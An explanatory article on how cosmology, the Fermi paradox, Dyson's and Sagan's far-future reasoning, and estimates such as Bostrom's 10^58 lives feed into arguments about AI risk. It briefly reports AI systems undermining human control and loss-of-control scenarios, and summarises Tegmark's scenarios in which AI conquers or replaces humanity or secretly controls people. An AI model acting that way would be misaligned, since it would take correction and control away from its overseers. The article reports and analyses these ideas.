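# The cosmic endowment, the Fermi paradox and the far future in arguments about AI risk

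## Where the cosmic view of AI came from

The cosmic view of AI is the idea that advanced artificial intelligence will determine what happens to life throughout the universe, not just to people on Earth. Its best-known advocates are astronomers, physicists and philosophers, and much of the reasoning behind it is older than modern AI. It grew out of the search for extraterrestrial life, cosmology and the nuclear debates of the early 1980s.

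The cosmic view builds on a more down-to-earth worry about AI. Developers are trying to build systems more capable than people, but they have no dependable way to give such a system exactly the goals they want. It might therefore pursue goals that nobody intended, and if it could also outmanoeuvre the people trying to correct it, the result might be irreversible. Researchers call this loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The early computing figures Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of the concern decades ago. Experts still disagree. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour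 in time. Today's systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine human control, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this does not show that they could cause a full loss of control.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The case for treating AI as an existential risk doesn't have to involve other stars, and ideas about them entered the discussion separately.

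### The Drake equation and the lifetime of civilisations

In November 1961 a small group of scientists met at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in the United States to discuss life on other worlds. The astronomer Frank Drake had devised a formula for the number of detectable civilisations that exist in the galaxy at one time. The Drake equation multiplies seven factors:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

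Carl Sagan, a young planetary scientist who later became famous for popularising astronomy, attended the meeting. In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), he estimated every factor.

| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Average number of stars that form in the galaxy each year | 10 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 1 |
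| ne | Planets per system with conditions that favour the origin of life | 1 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life develops | 1 |
| fi | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence and the ability to handle objects arise | 0.1 |
| fc | Fraction of those on which a technical civilisation arises | 0.1 |
| L | Years for which such a civilisation lasts and can communicate | 10 million |

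The first six factors multiply to 0.1, so on these figures the number of civilisations is a tenth of L, their average lifetime in years. Sagan had no data on L, since the only technical civilisation he knew of had not ended yet. At one extreme he considered, civilisations destroy themselves within a hundred years of learning to communicate across space, and the galaxy holds fewer than ten at a time. At the other, they avoid self-destruction and last more than a hundred million years, and there are more than ten million. Sagan's own figure of a million civilisations assumes that at least a few per cent avoid self-destruction. If one civilisation in a hundred lasts a billion years, the average lifetime is ten million years even if the other ninety-nine end at once. For Earth, he thought it a "sober possibility" that its technical civilisation would last only decades.

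Astronomers have improved their estimates of several of the other factors, but L remains highly uncertain, according to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). L depends on how societies behave, which astronomy does little to explain.

Sagan had turned a political question, whether a species survives its own weapons, into a quantity in an astronomical formula. He called the dangerous period "technological adolescence". The website Big Think quotes him as saying that only a "pitiful few" civilisations would escape the trap set by "their technology and their passions". The 1963 paper also includes a suggestion from another astronomer, Sebastian von Hoerner, that the first messages between civilisations would carry advice on avoiding self-destruction.

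The metaphor of adolescence implies that the danger passes. Sagan wrote that a civilisation that survives its first hundred years would be unlikely to destroy itself afterwards, but he gave little argument for this. A civilisation that keeps inventing more powerful technologies might face the same danger repeatedly.

### The silent sky

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the number of places where life could arise and the lack of any sign of other civilisations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was over lunch in 1950 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argued from the recollections of people at the table that Fermi was questioning whether anyone could travel between the stars, not whether aliens exist. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting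 that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. Eleven years later, Drake's equation included the lifetime of such civilisations as the term L.

Michael Hart made the stronger argument, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", in 1975, and Gray found the phrase "Fermi paradox" in print no earlier than 1977. Gray also objects to the word "paradox", because Hart's conclusion follows only if interstellar travel is feasible, settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, and they would then stay for millions of years, and nobody has established any of these.

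In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could explore the galaxy with self-replicating probes instead of living travellers. These spacecraft would build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward, so their number would grow exponentially. Tipler estimated that, with ordinary rockets, they could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years, less than a thirtieth of its age. The probe needed a machine with "intelligence comparable to the human level", so AI was already part of the Fermi argument by then, as a means of exploring space.

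How visible such a civilisation would be depends partly on how much energy it uses. The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by their energy use. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilisation uses the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation the output of its galaxy. This energy ends up as waste heat, which astronomers can look for. Radio signals and waste heat from large structures are both examples of technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology.

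### Dyson and Sagan on the far future

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked in *Time without end* (1979) whether life could survive indefinitely in a universe that expands for ever, and gave a tentative yes. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on the particular substance. If so, life can move from flesh and blood into something hardier, perhaps a "sentient computer" or a cloud of charged dust. Dyson adopted this assumption as a working hypothesis because he was, he wrote, a philosophical optimist, and he accepted that if it is false, life ends when the warm places run out of energy.

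The rest of the argument is about heat. As the universe cools, a form of life could cool with it. Dyson supposed that a creature at half the temperature would think at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. But the creature must also get rid of its waste heat. Dyson calculated that the most power a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the creature's power use falls only with the square, so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. His solution was for a society to hibernate for a growing share of the time and go on radiating heat while it slept. It could then have an infinite amount of experience using a finite amount of energy. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about as much energy for all of eternity as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

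Dyson's model universe expands more and more slowly, but astronomers found in 1998 that the real universe's expansion is speeding up, so his result does not apply as it stands. His approach, which treated the remote future of life as a problem physicists could work on with numbers, has lasted better. He complained that the few existing papers on the end of the universe had an "apologetic or jocular" tone, as if their writers did not want anyone to take them seriously. The papers he listed included one by Martin Rees from 1969.

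Sagan brought the distant future into a policy dispute four years after Dyson's paper. He and four colleagues had calculated that soot and dust from a nuclear war would darken and chill the Earth, an effect now called nuclear winter. A war might therefore kill everyone, whereas the highest earlier estimates were several hundred million deaths. Some people argued that the difference was only a factor of ten. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, answered by counting the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. That future spans 100,000 lifetimes, so with roughly five billion people alive at any time, the total comes to 500 trillion people. By this measure, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

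Sagan's calculation assumes that humans stay on Earth and that their population does not grow. He needed only the ordinary lifespan of a species to reach his factor of a million. Later writers added the settlement of space, which multiplies a number that was already very large. Schell (1982) had already expressed the underlying idea in *The fate of the Earth*, describing extinction as "the cancellation of all future generations of human beings". Philosophers have since used the name longtermism for the view that affecting the long-run future for the better is a key moral priority.

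Sagan opened the article by granting that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims, and he noted that some policymakers had dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist. He answered with a physical model of the danger, which put the threshold for triggering the climatic catastrophe at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. People who make the same argument about AI can use his figure of 500 trillion, but they have no comparable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

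### How AI entered the argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote in 2003 about the "astronomical waste" of leaving the stars unused. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field of thought could determine the fate of the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented AI in *Life 3.0* (2017) as the technology that could let life spread through the cosmos or cut it short. Rees, by then Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *On the Future* (2018) that the travellers who eventually leave the solar system would probably be post-human, meaning biological or electronic descendants of humanity that are no longer human in any ordinary sense.

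Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has since used the same imagery. His 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer is asked what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Von Hoerner had expected the first messages to contain this advice.

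The essay then sets out five kinds of risk, including AI systems with hostile aims, misuse by terrorists or dictators, and mass unemployment. Amodei keeps Sagan's image but makes no calculations about the cosmic future, and none of the five risks depends on aliens existing or on the size of the universe. He also warns against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and complains about language that sounds like science fiction.

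### Three separate claims

Other writers use more of the inheritance, often combining several arguments. According to a one-sentence summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, Tegmark went in one talk from the cosmic background radiation and the ultimate fate of the universe to what people must do to survive and flourish. This kind of argument can involve at least three claims. The first is that so much of the universe lies within reach that whatever decides its use matters enormously. The second is that the absence of any sign of alien civilisations is a warning, because it suggests that civilisations tend to die out early. The third is that machines will take over from humanity as the form of intelligence that carries on.

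Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If life almost never begins, for example, we see no signs of other civilizations because none ever existed, and their absence is not evidence about humanity's prospects. The stakes would be just as large, and people might settle the galaxy themselves, with machines as their tools.

If no craft can survive a journey between stars, humanity can only ever reach the resources of the solar system, and the absence of alien visitors needs no further explanation. But if life and technology arise often and thorough searches still detect no signals, one possible reason would be that civilizations don't last long. The warning that ours may be short-lived too could then be sound even though there is little to gain in space, and even if civilizations usually end through nuclear war or disease and no machine ever outlives its makers.

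Machines might also replace people on Earth without ever spreading beyond the solar system, and the sky might be quiet simply because life seldom starts. Whether that replacement would be a loss is a question of value, separate from the forecast of whether it will happen. The answer depends largely on an assumption Dyson made out of optimism, that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. If he was wrong, the machines that replaced people might have no experiences at all.

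## How much of the universe could be reached and used

The claim that an enormous amount is at stake in space depends on how many galaxies a civilisation from Earth could reach and what it could do with them. The most widely quoted estimate of what is at stake, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is at least 10^58 human lives. Bostrom multiplied several estimates to get this number. Some come from astronomy and are fairly secure, but others concern machines that nobody has built.

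### Why expansion sets a limit

Most galaxies are moving away from ours because the space between them is expanding, and the expansion has been speeding up for about six billion years. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unexplained energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands, while matter thins out. Dark energy will therefore increasingly dominate the expansion, until the distances between groups of galaxies double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds each group together, so the Milky Way will stay with the rest of the Local Group, a collection of 55 galaxies.

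The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how far anything leaving Earth today could get. He measures distances on a map of the universe as it is now, on which each galaxy keeps its place while space stretches. Once distances have doubled, light that travels one light year covers only half a light year on this map. If the expansion had already settled into its final rate, a ray of light would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the 12 billion before. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years.

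The distance is the integral of c/a(t) from now to the infinite future, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space compared with today. The integral is finite if a(t) grows exponentially, but it would be infinite if the expansion were slowing down. Ord's result for the actual universe is 16.5 billion light years, a little under 17.3 billion because space is currently expanding slightly faster than its eventual rate.

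The sphere with this radius is the reachable universe for something moving at the speed of light. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Astronomers can see much further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light now arriving from the most distant regions set out when those regions were far closer. Some of the reachable galaxies are already receding faster than light, but a signal can still catch them because expansion also carries the signal away from Earth.

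The limit moves inwards on the map by about one light year per year, and by Ord's figure three galaxies pass out of reach each year on average. People sometimes exaggerate this loss, as when a commenter on the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom: how big is the cosmic endowment?* wrote that every second of delay loses entire galaxies. A year's delay would lose one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies, a million years about 0.02 per cent, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be within reach.

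Ord concludes that there is little reason to hurry. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch by as little as one part in five billion.

All of this assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy with a number called w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which equals −1 if the density never changes. For values between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate and the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. Above −1/3, the limit would disappear. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time. When Ord was writing, measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. In 2025 a large galaxy survey, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, reported hints that dark energy has been weakening, though the evidence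 fell short of physicists' usual standard for a discovery. If dark energy keeps weakening, the limit could be further away than 16.5 billion light years, or there might be no limit.

### Why a coasting probe slows down

No spacecraft can travel at the speed of light. If a craft could hold a constant fraction of that speed, it would reach the same fraction of the distance that light can, and the number of galaxies within reach would be proportional to the cube of that fraction. At a tenth of the speed of light, a craft could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as light can.

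A craft needs thrust to hold a constant speed, though, because with its engines off it slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, even in empty space. Galaxies further along its route are receding in the direction of travel, so it passes each one a little more slowly than the last. By the time the distances between galaxies have doubled, a coasting craft has half the momentum it started with. Light loses momentum in the same way, but since it cannot slow down, its wavelength stretches instead.

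The expansion of the universe slows fast probes less than slow ones because, under relativity, an object near the speed of light can lose half its momentum but little of its speed. After distances had doubled, a probe that started at 99 per cent of light speed would still be moving at 96 per cent, whereas one that started at 50 per cent would have slowed to 28 per cent. Ord suggests that travellers could make up the loss by stopping at galaxies on the way and accelerating again. They could also use the slowing to brake without fuel at the end of the journey, but this can reduce the distance they cover by up to half.

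### Launching probes to billions of galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within range. They used a method called exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do on purpose anything that already happens in nature, and to automate any task that can be done. Self-copying machines and AI follow from these assumptions, and they expect people to have both "over the next few millennia".

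Like Tipler's probes, these would copy themselves on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the replicator, the part that does the copying, would have a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their example from nature is the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. As an upper limit, they used a 500-tonne replicator from a detailed 1980 design.

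The launches need a great deal of energy. The plan is to get it by dismantling Mercury and using the metal to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of mirrors and collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of their power throws material into space, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half the material is good enough to make collectors, and making them takes five years. The finished collectors beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

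Sunlight at Mercury's distance is strong enough that each five-year cycle could multiply the collecting area several hundredfold, so about six cycles would surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The finished mirrors would average half a millimetre thick. Dismantling the planet takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes, so the pace depends on how quickly the machines can build more machines.

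The machines are the doubtful part, because nobody has built a factory that turns raw rock into a complete copy of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works, which is true of any exponential process. Some engineers are optimistic. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. He also thinks that the language models behind today's AI are poorly suited to machines that must sense and handle the physical world, and that starships would need a different kind of AI.

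Once the collectors are in place, a fixed launcher such as a magnetic gun accelerates the probes, so they need fuel only for braking. The amount needed rises steeply with speed. To stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, a rocket powered by nuclear fission would need to start with more mass than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each type of rocket to a speed it could brake from.

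| | 50% of light speed | 80% of light speed | 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rocket | Nuclear fission | Nuclear fusion | Antimatter |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kilograms |
| Greatest distance (light years) | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
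| Total launch energy (joules) | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 5.3 × 10^29 |
| Time to collect that energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title is the figure for the fusion probes. Coasting reduces how far a probe can get. A craft that held half the speed of light all the way would travel about twice as far as the 4 billion light years in the first column. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies.

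Some of the inputs are optimistic. The energy estimate for the antimatter probes counts only the energy in the fuel, which assumes that factories can make antimatter without waste. The estimate also depends heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. With the 500-tonne version, the energy required rises from six hours of the Sun's output to 11,400 years of it. That would still be very short compared with the age of a galaxy, but a civilisation would have to devote its star's entire output to the project for longer than recorded history.

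Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. They expect only about one probe in 30 to survive the longest journeys, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. The number required grows exponentially with the density of the dust. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need some 700 trillion probes each.

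Armstrong and Sandberg say that reaching anything beyond the Local Group would then become problematic. But by their own formula, 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough within a tenth of the maximum distance, a region containing about four million galaxies. Space inside the Milky Way is much dustier than space outside it, so the probes might have to leave from staging posts beyond the galaxy's edge.

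### Reaching galaxies and bringing them together

A civilization could settle some galaxies that are too far away for it to bring their resources home. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, Beren (2026) starts from the same limit on travel and considers what probes would do on arrival and how they could send matter or energy back. He describes the engineering as "extremely speculative". A round trip has to fit inside the same limit as a one-way trip, so neither probes nor their signals can return from further away than half the radius of the reachable universe, or 8.2 billion light years. Ord estimates that about two billion galaxies lie within that distance.

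Centauri Dreams' *Autumn Among the Galaxy Clusters* (2024) describes a scenario from the physicist Dan Hooper in which a civilisation surrounds stars with Dyson spheres and uses their energy to move them towards its home before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. By collecting stars out to several tens of megaparsecs (roughly a hundred million light years), it could multiply its long-term energy supply by several thousand. That region is still tiny compared with the billions of light years that a one-way probe could cross.

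Bostrom's total doesn't require anyone to bring resources together, since each settled star can put its energy to use on the spot.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom starts with ordinary human beings, in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the LessWrong post reproduces. Pablo (2022), in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopaedia, gives Bostrom's estimate as 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, depending on the speed of the probes. The higher figure assumes probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed. It averages about 25 billion stars for each of Armstrong and Sandberg's four billion galaxies, a tenth of the number they give for the Milky Way.

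Bostrom then supposes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and that each person lives for a century. That makes 10^16 lives per planet, or 10^35 lives across 10^19 planets. Sagan's 500 trillion future people, all on Earth, would be a tiny fraction of this. Bostrom points out that the number could be many orders of magnitude higher if people lived in rotating space settlements instead of on planets.

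Bostrom's much larger figure counts whole brain emulations, which are computer programs that copy the workings of a person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. To estimate how many emulations the stars could power, he needed to know how much computing a given amount of energy can support.

A bit is a single unit of information, a zero or a one. Computers often erase bits, which means resetting them to zero whatever they were before. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing the Sun's power by this number gives the most bits that a computer at room temperature could erase each second if it used all the Sun's light.

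| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power of a star like the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | Measurement |
| Least energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules | Thermodynamics |
| Operations per second at each star | 10^47 | Computers use all the starlight and work close to the Landauer limit |
| Stars reached | 10^20 | Galaxy counts, and probes at 99% of light speed |
| Time for which a star shines | 10^18 seconds | Physics of stars |
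| Total operations | 10^85 | The three previous rows multiplied together |
| Operations for one emulated life | 10^27 | A brain needs about 10^18 operations a second for 100 years |
| Emulated lives | 10^58 | Total operations divided by operations per life |

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* repeats the book's totals of 10^85 operations and 10^58 lives. All the values are rounded. A century is about three billion seconds, so a life should take nearer 3 × 10^27 operations than the 10^27 these totals imply, but a factor of three makes little difference to an estimate of 10^58 lives.

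Bostrom assumes too few stars and overestimates their brightness, and the two errors roughly cancel out. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least ten times Bostrom's figure. But Bostrom treats every star as if it were as bright as the Sun, and most are much dimmer. His stars produce 4 × 10^46 watts in total, the same as Ord's estimate of the power available to a civilisation that fills the reachable universe.

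Timing is more of a problem. Even at the speed of light, probes would take about 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies, and most of today's Sun-like stars will have burnt out by then. Smaller stars will still be shining, and black holes are another possible source of energy. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could capture that energy, the starlight it missed on the way would make little difference to its total supply.

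The emulated total is 10^23 times the biological one, mainly because people on planets leave nearly all of their star's light unused. The bodies of a billion people run on about 10^11 watts, while a star like the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26, nearly all of which Bostrom's computers would use. An emulation at the Landauer limit would also run on only about 0.003 watts, compared with about 20 for a living brain, so a century of thought would take roughly as much energy as one person's food for a day.

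### How much the answer depends on its inputs

The Sun's power output is measured directly, and Landauer's principle follows from well-established thermodynamics. The number of galaxies in range is less certain because it depends on surveys and the standard model of cosmology. However, Ord's count and Armstrong and Sandberg's differ only by a factor of about five, even though they assumed different speeds.

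The engineering assumptions are much less certain. They include self-copying probes that still work after billions of years in space, collectors around every star, and computers close to the physical limit of efficiency. Much of the background work was informal. Armstrong and Sandberg based their plan for Mercury on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who also designed a computer that would use a star's entire energy output. Bradbury (1999) warned readers of *Matrioshka Brains* that it "has not been peer reviewed" and that they should cite it only if they could convince themselves it was accurate.

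The calculation also mixes units by treating each operation in the emulated brain as the erasure of one bit. If the emulation does arithmetic on long numbers, each operation could erase hundreds of bits, and the total would fall accordingly.

The estimate depends heavily on the speed of the probes and the amount of computing a mind requires. At 50 per cent of light speed, the probes would reach 116 million galaxies instead of 4.13 billion, which divides the total by 36. Bostrom assumes that a mind requires 10^18 operations a second, but nobody knows how much detail an emulation would have to include. If it had to track the chemistry inside brain cells, it might need 10,000 times as many.

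| Speed of probes | Brain needs 10^18 operations per second | Brain needs 10^22 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed | 10^58 lives | 10^54 lives |
| 50% of light speed | 3 × 10^56 lives | 3 × 10^52 lives |

The least favourable combination is several hundred thousand times smaller than Bostrom's figure, yet it's still far larger than the biological total.

Other changes raise the number. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, so a computer running at 3 degrees above absolute zero, close to the present temperature of empty space, would do 100 times as much computation with the same energy. Space will keep cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that it will reach a minimum of about 10^-30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years, and that a civilisation could store its energy until then and compute extremely slowly. In principle this would multiply the total by more than 10^30.

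Ord treats that as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help. Computers that avoid erasing bits could also get around the limit, at least in part. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a theoretical maximum of about 10^120 operations from the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, which is 10^35 times Bostrom's figure. Bostrom describes 10^58 as a conservative minimum. It is conservative about temperature and sources of energy, but not about whether anyone could build the probes and computers.

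Rival civilisations could also reduce humanity's share, and Bostrom assumes that there are none.

Most of the 58 zeros in Bostrom's total come from assuming that all of a star's light would power very efficient computers, and from counting the minds that run on them, rather than from the size of the universe. If no probe ever left the Local Group, the same method would give about 10^50 lives. A single star like the Sun would support 10^38, a thousand times more than all the biological humans Bostrom imagines on planets across billions of galaxies.

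Bostrom's decision to count an emulated person's life as a human life is philosophical. He also shares Dyson's assumption that a computer could have experiences. No measurement of stars or computers can settle either point. If emulations have no experiences, the 10^85 operations produce no lives, and only the biological figure of 10^35 lives remains.

Even if computers can have experiences, it may not make sense to measure those experiences in human lives. Pablo says the estimates use humans only as a convenient unit. Another LessWrong commenter objects that digital minds might be copyable, almost immortal, or organised more like swarms than individuals. A civilisation of that kind could use all 10^85 operations without containing anything that corresponds to a hundred-year human life.

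## Why AI is cast as the turning point: Tegmark's Life 3.0

Bostrom reaches his total by assuming that probes and computers fill billions of galaxies, and that someone has decided what to use them for. Tegmark's best-selling *Life 3.0* explains how AI could provide this technology, and why people alive today might decide how it is used.

### Three stages of life

Tegmark (2017) defines life as a process that can keep its complexity and copy itself. In his terms, an organism's hardware is its body, and its software is the information that determines how it behaves. He divides life into stages by how much of itself it can redesign.

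| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 (biological) | Evolves | Evolves | Bacteria |
| Life 2.0 (cultural) | Evolves | Life designs much of it, by learning | Humans |
| Life 3.0 (technological) | Life designs it | Life designs it | A future AI |

The boundaries are loose. According to detailed reading notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, Tegmark would class mice as 1.1, because they learn but pass little on, and today's humans as 2.1, because they can make minor changes to their bodies, such as implanting pacemakers or artificial knees.

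Human bodies are poorly suited to space travel because they need air and food and wear out within a century. Life 3.0 could design a body better suited to it.

Tegmark thinks the change could come quickly, through what I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. An AI that is good at designing AI builds a better version of itself, which builds an even better one. The book opens with a story in which a secret team inside a company switches on an AI of this kind, called Prometheus, at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus finishes its first redesign within an hour, and by nightfall the tenth version is ready to earn money online. The story illustrates the idea but isn't evidence of how fast real systems would improve.

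### Twelve scenarios

In his chapter "Aftermath", Tegmark imagines twelve ways the next 10,000 years could go. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises who is in charge in each and what happens to humanity. It leaves out space settlement, so the last column below is inferred from who controls advanced technology. Uploads are people who live on as brain emulations, and cyborgs are human-machine hybrids.

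| Scenario | Who holds power | Do humans survive? | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, under property rights | Yes | Open to any owner with the means, probably machines first |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that openly enforces strict rules | Yes | The AI decides |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, without private property | Yes | Possible, without a superintelligence to help |
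| Gatekeeper | An AI that blocks any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | Yes | Limited, because technology stops advancing |
| Protector god | A hidden AI that lets people feel in control | Yes | The AI can quietly help or hinder |
| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | Yes | Those humans decide |
| Conquerors | AI | No | Serves the AI's goals |
| Descendants | AIs that replace humanity gently | No | The AIs inherit it |
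| Zookeeper | AI | Some, in captivity | The AI decides |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research | Yes | Limited by the ban |
| Reversion | Humans in a pre-technological society | Yes | None |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No | None |

Somebody builds a superintelligence in eight of the twelve, and humanity dies out in three. The list gives no probabilities.

AI could settle much of space even if the outcome for people were among the worst. The AIs in Tegmark's "conquerors" scenario could fill as many galaxies as the one in his "benevolent dictator" scenario. Tegmark also thinks that a universe full of unconscious AIs would be a "meaningless waste of space", however impressive their buildings. His hopes for the cosmos therefore depend on Dyson's assumption that a mind need not be made of flesh.

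### Getting more out of matter

In *Our Next Billion Years*, adapted from the book's chapter on the cosmic endowment, Tegmark argues that a civilisation at the limits of technology would need only one resource, ordinary matter, because it could rearrange matter into anything else. It could do more by finding more matter or getting more energy from each kilogram. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the maximum, about 9 × 10^16 joules per kilogram, and existing methods release very little of it.

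| Method | Share of the mass that becomes energy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Digesting a chocolate bar | 0.00000001% | Chemical reactions |
| Burning diesel | 0.00000005% | Chemical reactions |
| Nuclear reactor | 0.08% | Splits uranium atoms |
| Dyson sphere around the Sun | 0.08% | Collects sunlight until the Sun becomes a red giant |
| Dyson sphere around a black hole | Up to 42% | Collects radiation from gas that heats up as it falls in |
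| "Sphalerizer" | About 50% | Compresses matter until its quarks turn into lighter particles |

The Dyson sphere is no more efficient than a reactor because the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells up, and fusion turns less than 1 per cent of that hydrogen's mass into energy.

Falling gas already powers quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies, so the black hole method relies on a process that astronomers can observe. The 42 per cent applies to a hole that spins as fast as physics allows. Gas can circle closer to such a hole before it plunges in, so it gives up more energy. Ord's figure of 5.7 per cent is for a hole that does not spin.

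The sphalerizer is much more speculative. It would work like a diesel engine, but at a couple of quadrillion degrees, and Tegmark puts its efficiency at a billion times that of diesel. It depends on sphalerons, which physicists have predicted but never observed.

Stephen Hawking suggested a different power source, the radiation that black holes themselves should give off as they evaporate. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10^67 years to evaporate. Smaller ones radiate faster but don't last as long, so a useful one would have to be the right size, and nobody knows how to make one.

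Replacing starlight with the best black hole method would multiply the energy from each kilogram by about 500. That would increase Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives by less than three orders of magnitude.

Tegmark also quotes a limit on computing from Seth Lloyd, a quantum computing researcher at MIT, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd's more practical design, which stores one bit on each atom, could perform about 5 × 10^40. Bostrom allows only 10^47 for an entire star because his limit comes from the heat that a computer produces when it erases bits, while Lloyd's comes from how fast matter with a given amount of energy can change its state.

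### Settling space and staying in control

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes carry everything they need to copy themselves, but Tegmark proposes sending less. The home civilisation uses a laser to push a light sail carrying a "seed probe", a robot that can land on an asteroid and build an antenna. It then transmits the rest of the instructions at the speed of light, and the new colony builds its own lasers and launches more probes.

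If each hop covers 10 light years in 20 years, and building takes another 10, the frontier advances at a third of the speed of light. A ten-year stop hardly matters on trips between galaxies, so the average there would be close to half the speed of light, if the probes could hold that speed.

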